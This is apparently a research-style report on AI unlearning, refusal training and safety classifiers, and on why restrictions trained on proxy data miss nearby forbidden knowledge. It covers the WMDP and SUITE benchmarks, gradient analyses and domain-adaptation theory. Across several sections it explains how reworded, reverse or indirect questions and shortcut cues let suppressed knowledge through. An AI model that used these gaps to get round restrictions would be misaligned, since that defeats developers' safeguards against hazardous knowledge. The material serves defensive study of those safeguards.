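# How restrictions on AI models generalise when the forbidden data is unavailable

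## What is a restriction on a model, and why may the forbidden data be missing?

A restriction on an AI model is any change a developer makes to the model, its training data or the filters around it to try to block certain knowledge or behaviour, such as the details of a weapon, the medical history of a named person or the text of a copyrighted novel. To build a restriction, developers normally need examples of what they want to block, but often they cannot get them. They then train on something similar and hope the effect extends to the real material.

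Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that produce text a small piece at a time. A model's output depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it. Training sets these weights. The developer feeds in text, has the model predict each next piece, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly to lower the loss. This process repeats many times. Fine-tuning is further training, usually with a much smaller dataset and a narrower purpose. The model's knowledge of a shuttle launch, for example, is stored in weights that also affect its other output, not in a table of facts that someone could edit. A developer who wants to remove that knowledge therefore usually needs examples to do so.

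### Five kinds of restriction

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer has, or at least no longer shows, chosen knowledge. Refusal training is a smaller change, in which the developer fine-tunes the model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in the weights. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a public test of hazardous knowledge, called refusal training the primary safeguard of the time and noted that attackers could get round it. A classifier is a separate AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones and leaves the model unchanged. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares it to the spam filter in an email inbox.

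Anyone who holds a model's weights, or can use a service to train it further, may try to restore forbidden behaviour by harmful fine-tuning. Some developers prepare the weights in advance so that such training fails or becomes very expensive, which is called resistance to harmful fine-tuning. The earliest restriction is data removal, in which the developer takes the forbidden material out before training begins. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) describes how this is done for image generators. The developer chooses the concepts to filter, defines each one, finds the training images that show it, and trains on what remains.

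All of these depend on someone identifying the forbidden material, either with examples or with a list of warning signs. If they identify the wrong material, the restriction will cover the wrong material too.

### Forgetting one disaster

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning with a harmless example, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in January 1986. The model should forget the disaster but keep all its other knowledge of spaceflight.

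The forbidden domain is the knowledge or behaviour that the developer wants to block. Here it consists of the facts of the Challenger accident, which Peleg and colleagues divide into 25 items. A permitted neighbour is harmless, closely related material that the model should still handle, such as the year of Challenger's first flight or the later loss of the shuttle Columbia. Some neighbours resemble the forbidden domain only superficially. A question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, a point on the ocean floor, shares a word with the forbidden domain, and a question about how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres has the same form as a forbidden question.

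Suppose the developer is not allowed to hold the inquiry's findings on the accident and has only a short newspaper summary. The summary is then the proxy, the available data used in place of the forbidden domain to train or test a restriction. If the restricted model cannot recall anything in the summary but can still recite the inquiry's findings, the restriction has a coverage gap, meaning that it blocks the proxy but misses forbidden material beyond it.

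### The unlearning objective

Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, give the general form as a sum of two terms. With the weighting factor that Li and colleagues put on the second term, it reads:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

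Here θ is the model's weights, and α is a number the developer picks. The forget set, D_f, contains examples of what the model must lose, and the retain set, D_r, contains examples of what it must keep. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make the total small.

The forget loss shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set. In gradient ascent, the simplest method, it is the ordinary loss with its sign reversed. Minimising it alone is dangerous, because a model that produces gibberish on every subject has a very low forget loss. Peleg and colleagues note that gradient ascent often harms knowledge outside the forget set. To counter this, the retain loss grows as the model drifts from its old behaviour on the retain set. Li and colleagues measure that drift as the squared distance between the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text, and those of a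 frozen copy of the original. A large α protects more of the model but usually leaves more of the forbidden knowledge in place.

The formula includes only D_f, which approximates the forbidden domain, and not the domain itself. If a fact is in neither the forget set nor the retain set, whether the model keeps it depends on how the changes to the weights happen to affect it. Peleg and colleagues even say that the retain set defines the effective forget set. Li and colleagues saw something similar when they used general encyclopaedia text as their retain set. In an early version of their paper, the unlearned model kept its college biology but lost much of its introductory virology, a permitted neighbouring subject that the encyclopaedia text did little to protect.

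### Why the exact data may be missing

Sometimes the forbidden data is missing only because collecting it takes work, but in other cases no amount of work would produce it. Zhu and colleagues describe how building the WMDP forget set meant defining a threat, choosing subfields, searching databases and filtering the results, all of which has to be repeated for each new domain.

Nuclear weapons are an obvious subject on which data is classified. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier for nuclear conversations, according to Axios's *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The agency had to keep some information classified and the company had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic generated synthetic prompts to test the system. *Research Update* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes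 workshops on the security of nuclear sites and materials. The workshops did not cover weapons development because that would have required highly classified information. Much of the critical information about site security is also sensitive or classified, which the Forum considers a significant barrier for developers who want to design evaluations.

Other material is unlawful to possess. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), a press release, states that criminal liability for creating or possessing such images prevented developers from safety-testing their models. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the resulting law, ministers can now permit chosen organisations to possess image generators built to create such images, so that they can test them. This may allow some testing, but it does not obviously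 allow anyone to assemble a training set. For ethical and legal reasons, Creţu and colleagues instead measured whether filtered models could still produce an innocuous stand-in, a child wearing glasses.

A dataset may also be legal but too dangerous to compile. A collection of the most hazardous facts in biology would be useful to an attacker, whatever its purpose. For this reason, Li and colleagues wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge rather than the hazardous knowledge itself. They also withheld 122 biosecurity questions that they judged too sensitive to publish.

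Private data may be unavailable for several reasons. *RWKU* (Jin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark on forgetting famous people, notes that a forget set may itself contain private or copyrighted text, and it supplies only the name of the person to forget. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) considers someone who wants their details removed. That person can list what they would like the model to forget but cannot see which of those details the model memorised, so the list may be too short or too long. The organisation may also have deleted its records, including the retain set, which is the data the model should retain. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (2025) handles a deletion request that arrives after the original training data has gone by replacing the retain set with a surrogate dataset that has similar statistics.

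Outsiders who want to restrict somebody else's model may also lack the forbidden data because the developer hasn't disclosed the training corpus. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 points out of 100, and training data was among the topics they disclosed least about. Without the corpus, outsiders can't look up which documents taught the model a given fact.

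Finally, the forbidden text may not exist yet. Li and colleagues include AI's potential to help synthesise new knowledge in their list of biological threats. They expect that unlearning published research on enhanced pathogens would also remove much of what someone would need to develop a novel virus. That prediction concerns material that cannot be put in a forget set, because nobody has written it.

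Developers' ability to check their work differs between these cases. A government agency with the classified facts can test a restriction on the developer's behalf, and a group that has withheld a set of questions can run it privately. For knowledge that nobody has written down, developers have to use the proxy for testing as well as training, so a gap in its coverage could go unnoticed for a long time.

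### Two questions and three distances

People who ask whether a restriction "generalises" may be asking about substitution, which is whether training on a substitute blocks the real material, or about variation, which is whether training on given material blocks other versions of it. In the shuttle example, substitution concerns whether training on the newspaper summary removes the inquiry's findings. Variation concerns whether a model trained to forget the figure of 73 seconds will still produce it when the question takes another form. Peleg and colleagues study variation on the forget side, since their training and test questions concern the same 25 facts.

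A good result on variation is weak evidence about substitution, because every fact in the test was also in the training set. A bad result is more worrying, because a model that still reveals facts in the forget set will probably reveal facts absent from it too. But even that inference can fail, because a broad proxy may damage a whole region of knowledge that a narrow, exact forget set would have left intact.

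It also matters how far the effect must generalise beyond the training data. Rewording requires the least generalisation, as when a developer trains on a question about how long after liftoff Challenger broke apart and a user asks the same thing in other words. An indirect question requires more, because it doesn't name the topic. Peleg and colleagues ask how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred, so the model must work out which disaster this was before it can answer. They also reverse questions, giving the 73 seconds and asking which shuttle it was. Reversed questions are hard to rank against the others, and Peleg and colleagues score them separately.

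The largest of the three distances lies between different facts in the same domain. A model that has lost the 73 seconds may still be able to name who was on board, and rephrasing one fact does not produce the other. Kim and colleagues tested this on a model that had memorised ten facts about each of 20 invented authors. They applied gradient ascent to five of the ten facts about each author they targeted. After 60 steps, the average probability of the correct answers had dropped from 0.995 to 0.312 on the targeted facts and from 0.996 to 0.624 on the other five. It had also dropped from 0.995 to 0.658 for authors they had not targeted, so the loss on the omitted facts was mostly general damage. Gradient ascent is a crude method and this version had no retain loss, so other methods might do better. But substitution nearly always involves this distance, because a proxy lacks some of the real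 facts.

### WMDP

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public test designed for this situation. The published version by Li and colleagues has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores 25 per cent, and researchers treat a fall towards that level as a sign that the knowledge has gone or at least become hard to reach. In the early version of the paper, unlearning lowered Yi-34B's score on the biology questions from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent. The model's score on MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, fell from 72.9 to 69.0 per cent.

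WMDP's design is based on dividing each field into three levels of hazard. The lowest level is general knowledge, which the model should keep. The middle level is expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or contributes to it, and the highest is the dangerous knowledge itself. WMDP covers only the middle level. This report calls the highest level the forbidden domain, the middle level the proxy, and the lowest level a permitted neighbour.

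According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. How good a proxy WMDP is remains debatable, partly because *SHRED* (2026), a paper on unlearning without a retain set, finds that the accompanying forget corpus contains answer keywords for 92.9 per cent of the 1,273 biology questions. A lower score therefore need not reflect any forgetting beyond that corpus.

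## Why would a defence trained on a proxy miss nearby material?

When a developer trains a restriction on a proxy, training produces one of a huge number of possible models that would all pass the same checks. A language model may have several billion weights, while a forget set may hold a few thousand examples. Each example adds a constraint on the weights, that a certain answer become unlikely, but there are far more weights than constraints. Many settings of the weights can therefore meet every constraint, just as two equations in five unknowns can have many solutions. One setting might remove the whole forbidden domain and another might suppress only the proxy, yet both could get the same score on held-out questions from the proxy.

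D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. To detect it, they trained models repeatedly, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary decisions in a training run, and then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary tests miss. In every application they examined, including medical imaging and language processing, models that scored equally well on the ordinary tests performed differently on the stress tests.

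Copies of a model that do equally well on familiar data can differ widely on unfamiliar data. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes earlier experiments in which every copy of a model scored above 99 per cent on familiar test data, while scores on unfamiliar data ranged, in the most variable case, from close to 0 to over 90 per cent. The tasks were simple and synthetic, and the experimenters had deliberately left certain types of example out of the training set, roughly as happens when a developer trains on a proxy. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports similar variation in image models that judge whether two objects are the same. Five runs of each model started from identical weights and differed only in how training grouped and ordered the examples. For one model, one of the five runs did much worse than the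 rest on all three unfamiliar test sets, and for another, two did.

None of these experiments involved a restriction, but unlearning and refusal training also fine-tune a model on a limited dataset, so the same findings probably apply to them.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural failure, where the training data rewards the wrong rule. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative about the diagnosis, so a classifier had to use them to get the best possible score on that data. In the shuttle example, a structural failure would occur if an article about the Challenger accident were accidentally included in the retain set, because training would then preserve facts the developer wanted to remove. If the article is in neither set, the data doesn't determine whether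 the model keeps those facts, which is underspecification.

### Shortcuts

When several rules fit the training data, training favours some over others. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules fit this data, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved to other corners. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over location.

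The same thing happens with real photographs and scans. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that failed to recognise cows on a beach because most of the cows in their training pictures stood on grass. A pneumonia detector learned to identify which hospital a scan came from, partly from a metal token on the image, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate in its predictions.

For a restriction, a shortcut feature is anything that separates the proxy from the permitted data without marking what is forbidden. Suppose every text in the shuttle forget set contains the word "Challenger" and no text in the retain set does. A model that withholds answers whenever the word appears would fit both sets perfectly. It would also refuse to give the depth of the Challenger Deep, and it would still answer a question about the shuttle disaster of January 1986. Less visible cues would work just as well.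 If the forget set consists of research papers and the retain set of encyclopaedia articles, academic style separates them, and a plainly worded description of the same forbidden procedure falls on the permitted side. (The section on safety fine-tuning takes up cues that researchers have found in trained defences.)

Collecting more of the same proxy data doesn't fix this. Geirhos and colleagues note that very large datasets still contain systematic biases, and that data alone rarely constrains a model enough. In the shuttle case, a thousand more texts that all contain "Challenger" would leave the shortcut intact. Adding a few permitted texts about the Challenger Deep to the retain set would penalise the model for relying on it.

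### What one training step does

The argument so far is that a gap is possible. A short calculation that Kim and colleagues use in their study of faulty deletion requests gives some idea of when to expect one.

Write L_D(θ) for the model's average loss on a set of questions D. The gradient g_D is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast that loss rises as the weight increases. Gradient ascent on a forget set F moves every weight in the direction that raises the forget-set loss:

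$$\theta' = \theta + \eta\, g_F$$

The number η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on any other set D changes by approximately the change in each weight times the sensitivity of D to that weight, added up over all the weights. That sum is an inner product:

$$L_D(\theta') - L_D(\theta) \approx \langle \theta' - \theta,\; g_D \rangle = \eta\,\langle g_F, g_D\rangle$$

Forgetting spreads from F to D to the extent that the two sets depend on the same weights in the same direction. If the inner product is near zero, the model's performance on D barely changes, however similar the two subjects are.

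A rise in the loss on D doesn't yet show that forgetting has spread, because the step may have made the model worse at everything. Kim and colleagues therefore subtract the rise on the retain set:

$$\text{carry-over to } D \approx \eta\,\big(\langle g_F, g_D\rangle - \langle g_F, g_{\text{retain}}\rangle\big)$$

Suppose a toy model has three weights and a step size of 0.1. Its gradient is (3, 0, 1) on the forget set, (0.2, 2, 1) on some nearby forbidden facts, and (0.1, 0.1, 1) on the retain set.

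| Set | Inner product with g_F | Rise in loss | Rise beyond the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| Nearby facts | 0.6 + 0 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Retain set | 0.3 + 0 + 1 = 1.3 | 0.13 | 0 |

The loss on the nearby facts rises by 0.16, of which 0.13 is general damage and 0.03 is real carry-over. The general damage comes mostly from the third weight, on which everything in the model depends. Someone who measured only the nearby facts might mistake this damage for a sign that the restriction was starting to generalise. The carry-over is small because the nearby facts depend mainly on the second weight, and the step doesn't change that weight, since the forget set's gradient is zero there.

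This also suggests that, of the many possible solutions, training will tend to reach one that leaves some forbidden facts intact. Gradient training starts from the original model and moves it only along directions that matter to the training examples, so a forbidden fact that relies on other directions survives by default.

Adding a retain loss can make the gap worse. In the variant called gradient difference, the step also includes a term for lowering the ordinary loss on the retain set, so the weights move by η(g_F − αg_retain). With α = 1 in the toy model, the forget-set loss still rises by 0.87 and the retain-set loss by only 0.028, as the developer wanted. But the loss on the nearby forbidden facts rises by 0.038, compared with 0.16 without the retain loss. The retain loss protects these facts almost as well as the permitted material because both use the third weight.

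### Facts requested, omitted and never learned

The experiment on invented authors described earlier tested this calculation. It used LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small language model from Meta, and authors from a benchmark called TOFU. The deletion request described there was incomplete because it named only five of the ten facts the model knew about each target author. Kim and colleagues also tried an over-broad request, which named the same five facts and five more that the model had never learned. The retain set covered the benchmark's other 180 authors.

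The table gives the average probability of the correct answer as gradient ascent proceeds.

| Steps | Incomplete: requested | Incomplete: omitted | Incomplete: retain set | Over-broad: requested | Over-broad: omitted | Over-broad: retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.981 |
| 24 | 0.650 | 0.901 | 0.888 | 0.623 | 0.734 | 0.744 |
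| 36 | 0.442 | 0.740 | 0.749 | 0.410 | 0.485 | 0.485 |
| 60 | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

Under the incomplete request, the omitted facts follow the retain set almost exactly. They end about 0.03 below it, while the requested facts end about 0.35 below it, although both groups describe the same people. The gradient calculation, which Kim and colleagues repeated at every step, is consistent with this result because the carry-over to the omitted facts stays near zero throughout.

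Adding the never-learned facts to the request mostly damaged the retain set. After the same number of steps, the requested facts ended slightly lower, at 0.29, but the retain set fell to 0.41. Comparing the two requests at equal damage is fairer. When the retain set had fallen to about 0.75, the requested facts were at 0.44 with the incomplete request and 0.62 with the over-broad one.

Kim and colleagues explain this by splitting the forget gradient into two parts, one for the learned facts and one for the never-learned facts. The first part overlaps little with the retain set's gradient because it concerns specific memorised answers. The second has no memorised answers to act on, so it pushes against the model's general ability to answer questions about authors and overlaps heavily with the retain set's gradient. The over-broad request also lowered the probability of correct answers to questions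 about real authors from an already low 0.058 to 0.004, whereas the probability ended at 0.063 under the incomplete request.

The omitted facts fell much further, to 0.38, under the over-broad request. A developer who tested only those facts would think that padding the forget set had closed the coverage gap, but the distance between the omitted facts and the retain set had hardly changed.

A proxy for hazardous knowledge is prone to both faults at once, because whoever writes it can't see what the model knows. Kim and colleagues checked three larger forget sets assembled without the original training data, including one they built by extracting facts from the model with their own procedure. In these sets, 91, 68 and 54 per cent of the facts came from outside the original training set. The loss on the retain set rose from 0.45 by 3.53, 0.31 and 0.11 respectively. Carry-over to omitted facts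 was close to zero in all three cases.

It is uncertain how widely this result generalises. The controlled experiment had only 100 facts in each group, and both it and the gradient measurements on the larger sets used gradient ascent. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) notes that later researchers introduced negative preference optimisation, a gentler forget loss, to avoid the collapse that gradient ascent often causes. The one-step formula is also an approximation. Kim and colleagues offer it as a guide to the direction and relative size of an effect, and it can't predict the result of 60 steps. The main result doesn't depend on the formula, though, because the probabilities in the table are direct measurements.

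How far forgetting spreads may depend more on the kind of fact than on any of this. An invented author's birthplace has no bearing on the titles of her books, so a model has to memorise them separately. Facts in virology or chemistry explain one another, so a model may store them in a more connected way, and forgetting could well spread further among them.

### When do two facts share weights?

Researchers who try to change one stored fact in a model without affecting the rest have a similar problem, since an edit can spread to facts they didn't mean to change or fail to reach those it should. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes the cosine between two facts' gradients as an indicator of whether an edit to one will reach the other. For example, it pairs the fact that Leonardo DiCaprio is a citizen of the United States with the fact that he speaks English.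 The cosine is the inner product divided by the lengths of both gradients, so it measures only direction. In the toy model above, the forget set has a cosine of 0.23 with the nearby facts and 0.41 with the retain set, yet the loss rises slightly more on the nearby facts, so the cosine is not a reliable measure of how much is forgotten.

Overlap doesn't follow meaning very closely. In *RepSelect* (2026), unlearning one fact about a capital city transferred at 84 per cent to other facts about capitals written in the same sentence pattern. Transfer to German and Spanish translations of the original fact was only about 50 per cent, and transfer to Russian and Portuguese translations was weak. Facts of another type, such as that water contains hydrogen, overlapped by 7 to 10 per cent. *RepSelect* attributes the higher German and Spanish figures to words that look similar, such as "ist" and "es"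 for "is". If these results hold more widely, a proxy protects best against forbidden material that is worded like the proxy.

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) distinguishes two ways that editing one fact in a model can affect others. The edit can affect facts about the same entity, as when changing someone's birthplace alters other things the model outputs about that person. It can also affect facts on any topic if their internal representations are entangled with that of the edited fact, and tests organised by entity often miss these effects. A developer who picks test questions by topic could therefore overlook both harmless knowledge that an update destroys and forbidden knowledge that it leaves intact.

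Which facts survive unlearning also depends on the method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) measures how strongly each fact in a forget set is connected to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. After gradient ascent with a penalty on drift from the original model, the correlations fell to between −0.14 and −0.25 in all eight combinations of subject and model, so better-connected facts were less likely to survive. The proposed explanation is that these facts share weights with many others in the forget set, and unlearning each of those others damages the shared weights again. After a different method, which overrides the model's answers with fragmented knowledge, the correlation weakened but stayed positive. The reversed correlations are small, but they suggest that the facts that survive gradient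 ascent will tend to be isolated ones, which an outsider is also least likely to think of when writing a proxy.

One response is to widen the forget set. *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models* (2026) starts with the original forget set and links it to other questions and answers that might help someone recover the target. It uses five signs of relatedness, including agreement between gradients, and applies graded unlearning to facts one or two links away. This could help when the developer has the neighbouring facts and didn't think to include them, but it can't add links to facts that nobody can write down.

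### The domain-adaptation bound

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) studies classifiers that are trained on one kind of data and used on another, such as a spam filter trained on one group's email and then given to a new user. The classifier gives every input one of two labels, which for a restriction would be "block" and "allow". The training data, called the source S, would be the proxy mixed with permitted material. The data the classifier is later used on, called the target T, would be the real forbidden domain mixed with permitted material. This setup fits a filter closely but fits unlearning less well, because unlearning doesn't produce an explicit decision.

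Let h be the trained classifier and H the class of all classifiers the training method could have produced. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target error satisfies

$$\epsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\hat d_{H\Delta H}(U_S, U_T) + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}} + \lambda$$

The first term, ε_S(h), is the error on the source. This is the only one that training on a proxy directly reduces.

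The second is half the divergence between the two kinds of data, estimated from unlabelled samples U_S and U_T. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the pair disagrees on the source and how often it disagrees on the target. This quantifies underspecification because it limits how often two classifiers that agree on the whole proxy can disagree on the real material.

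The third term accounts for having only m′ samples of each kind. In it, d is the VC dimension of H, which measures how many different labellings its classifiers can produce. For a network with billions of weights, d is enormous, so this term alone can easily exceed 1, which makes the bound numerically useless.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in H can achieve. If no classifier in H does well on both, λ is large, and a low error on the proxy doesn't guarantee a low error on the target.

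The proof compares h with that best joint classifier. The target error of h is at most the joint classifier's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target. That rate is at most their disagreement rate on the source plus half the divergence, and their disagreement rate on the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, apart from the sampling term.

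The right-hand side is only an upper limit on the target error, so a large value doesn't predict that a restriction will fail. Suppose the four terms are 0.02, 0.60, 0.05 and 0.03. The bound guarantees that the target error is at most 0.70, but the true error could still be 0.01. The bound is loose because its second term measures a worst case. If all the proxy texts use British spelling, all the target texts use American spelling, and H contains a classifier that detects spelling, the divergence takes its maximum value and the bound exceeds 1. A classifier that ignores spelling might still transfer without error. Ben-David and colleagues begin with a cruder bound that compares the two distributions on every measurable set of inputs, and they reject it partly because it inflates the result. Restricting the comparison to sets on which the classifiers in H can disagree makes the bound tighter,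 but it remains a worst case.

In practice, a developer who can't hold the forbidden data can't estimate the divergence or λ, because the first requires unlabelled samples from the target and the second requires labelled ones. This harder setting, in which the target data is unavailable during training, is called domain generalization. The survey *Domain Generalization* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) cites a detector of people in photographs that was 99.6 per cent accurate on its own dataset and 11.8 per cent on another.

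The usual approach is to train on several different sources and look for features they all share. For a restriction, this would mean using several dissimilar proxies. This is sensible, but Zhou and colleagues ask whether features that are stable across the available sources are guaranteed to stay stable on an unseen target, and they call for new theory to settle the question. They also note that specialised methods often do no better than ordinary training when large networks are thoroughly tuned.

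### A guarantee that depends on distance

Certified unlearning can offer a guarantee even with substitute data. A method is certified if the model it produces is statistically almost indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted records. Calculating this guarantee normally uses the original training data, but *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* replaces that data with a surrogate.

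The method estimates the curvature of the loss from the surrogate, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights move. It uses this to take one large corrective step away from the deleted records, and then adds random noise to the weights to hide the remaining error. The noise has to be proportional to Δ, an upper limit on the distance between the corrected weights and those that real retraining would have given. When the original and surrogate datasets are the same size, the limit has the form

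$$\Delta = A + B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\rho, \nu)$$

Here TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the original distribution ρ and the surrogate distribution ν assign to the same event. A is the error of taking a single step, which remains even with a perfect surrogate. B grows with the number of deleted records and the size of their gradient. A poor surrogate therefore requires more noise. Enough noise would preserve the guarantee however far ν is from ρ, though the model might then be of little use.

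The proof requires a strongly convex loss (one shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point), which large language models don't have. Most of the experiments used linear classifiers on image data. The true distance is also unknown when the original data is gone, so the method estimates it from the model and the surrogate, which weakens the certificate.

The guarantee also concerns the influence of particular records, not the model's abilities. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, a model retrained without the deleted pictures still classified 77.8 per cent of them correctly, because similar pictures remained in the training data. The model unlearned with a surrogate classified 77.3 per cent correctly, which counts as success because it is close to the retrained model's result. When the experimenters deleted a whole class of images from a partly linearised network, accuracy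 on that class fell to 5.1 per cent when unlearning used the surrogate and 4.2 per cent when it used statistics from the original data.

In all these tests, the experimenters had the deleted examples. The surrogate replaced the data the model was supposed to keep, and the corrective step used a gradient computed on the deleted examples. A developer who lacks the forbidden material can't compute that gradient. Extra noise wouldn't compensate, because the noise masks errors in the size and direction of a known correction, and this developer has no correction to apply.

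## Does unlearning hold when the question is reworded or asked indirectly?

A developer who has every forbidden fact needs no proxy data, but still can't list every question that could elicit those facts. If the model still reveals target knowledge when a question is reworded or asked indirectly, this is under-forgetting. Over-forgetting is the opposite error, where the model loses knowledge it should have kept.

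Both errors depend on what the unlearning method changes in the model. Two widely used methods, RMU and NPO, change quite different things.

### Scrambling activations or lowering probabilities

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) along with WMDP. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents every token (a word or part of one) as a long list of activations. RMU picks a random direction u before training starts. It then pushes the activations at one chosen layer towards that direction on forget text and holds them in place on retain text:

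$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(x_t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\,\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(x_t) - h_{\theta_0}(x_t)\rVert^2$$

Here h_θ(x_t) is the list of activations at token t, θ₀ is the original weights, |x| is the number of tokens in the text, and c sets how large the scrambled activations should be. If this works, the later layers receive much the same meaningless vector whatever the forget text was about, so they have nothing to produce an answer from. The loss doesn't refer to any particular answer, so the model only has to detect forget text and scramble it. Whether unlearning holds when a question is reworded or asked indirectly therefore depends a lot on which features the model uses to detect that text.

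Negative preference optimisation (NPO) works on the answers. For a question x with forbidden answer y, let r be the probability that the current model gives to y, divided by the probability that the original model gave to it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in D_f}\,\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

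The ratio r starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely. Differentiating the loss shows that each example pushes the weights in the same direction as in gradient ascent, but the push is multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 0.1, this multiplier is 1 at the start, 0.67 when the answer has become a thousand times less likely, and 0.18 when it has become ten billion times less likely. NPO therefore pushes less on answers that are already very unlikely, whereas gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength. Researchers usually add a retain loss as well.

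NPO lowers the probability of a specific answer to a specific question. If a user asks which shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, the answer is "Challenger", and a forget set made of direct questions contains no example that makes that answer to this reversed question less likely.

### The design of SUITE

Peleg and colleagues built a test and training corpus called SUITE (Selective Unlearning of Isolated Topics and Events) to measure both errors together. It covers the Challenger accident, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each topic has 25 facts, and each fact has a direct, a reverse and an indirect question. Each question is written as ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences.

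The model trains on the direct and reverse questions, and the indirect ones appear only in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training variants and Gemini 3 Pro wrote the test variants, so that a model couldn't do well just by adapting to one writer's style. Another language model judges the answers. The experimenters ask each question both alone and after a few harmless questions with answers, because a model that has just seen several questions answered is more likely to answer the next one. A fact counts as known if the model reveals it in response to any version of a question.

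On the retain side, SUITE has 16 tiers of questions, numbered 0 to 15 by their distance from the forbidden topic. Tier 0 covers the shuttle Challenger apart from its accident. The next tiers cover similar subjects, such as the shuttle Columbia, and the distant ones cover other accidents and space missions. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test, so they show whether protection for nearby subjects extends to those further away. SUITE also has lexical controls, like the earlier question about the Challenger Deep, and syntactic controls, like the one about Usain Bolt. General-knowledge questions check for wider damage. For all of these, the score is the average accuracy.

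### What direct questions miss

Peleg and colleagues cut SUITE down to match the design of an earlier dataset, to see how much a narrower dataset would hide. The cut-down version has only direct questions in its forget set and only questions about similar subjects (tiers 1 to 5) in its retain set. They unlearned the Challenger topic from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, once with the cut-down version and once with the whole training set, and scored every resulting model on the full test.

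In the table, the percentage before each arrow comes from training on the cut-down version, and the percentage after it comes from training on SUITE. Each of the 25 facts is worth 4 percentage points.

| Method | Known, direct | Known, direct or indirect | Known, reverse | Known, any question | Retain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 51.1 |
| RMU | 4 → 8 | 80 → 68 | 100 → 96 | 100 → 100 | 46.9 → 49.8 |
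| NPO | 16 → 8 | 28 → 12 | 92 → 0 | 96 → 12 | 40.8 → 39.8 |
| Gradient difference | 0 → 4 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 0 | 16 → 4 | 23.8 → 45.2 |
| JensUn | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 45.7 → 49.1 |
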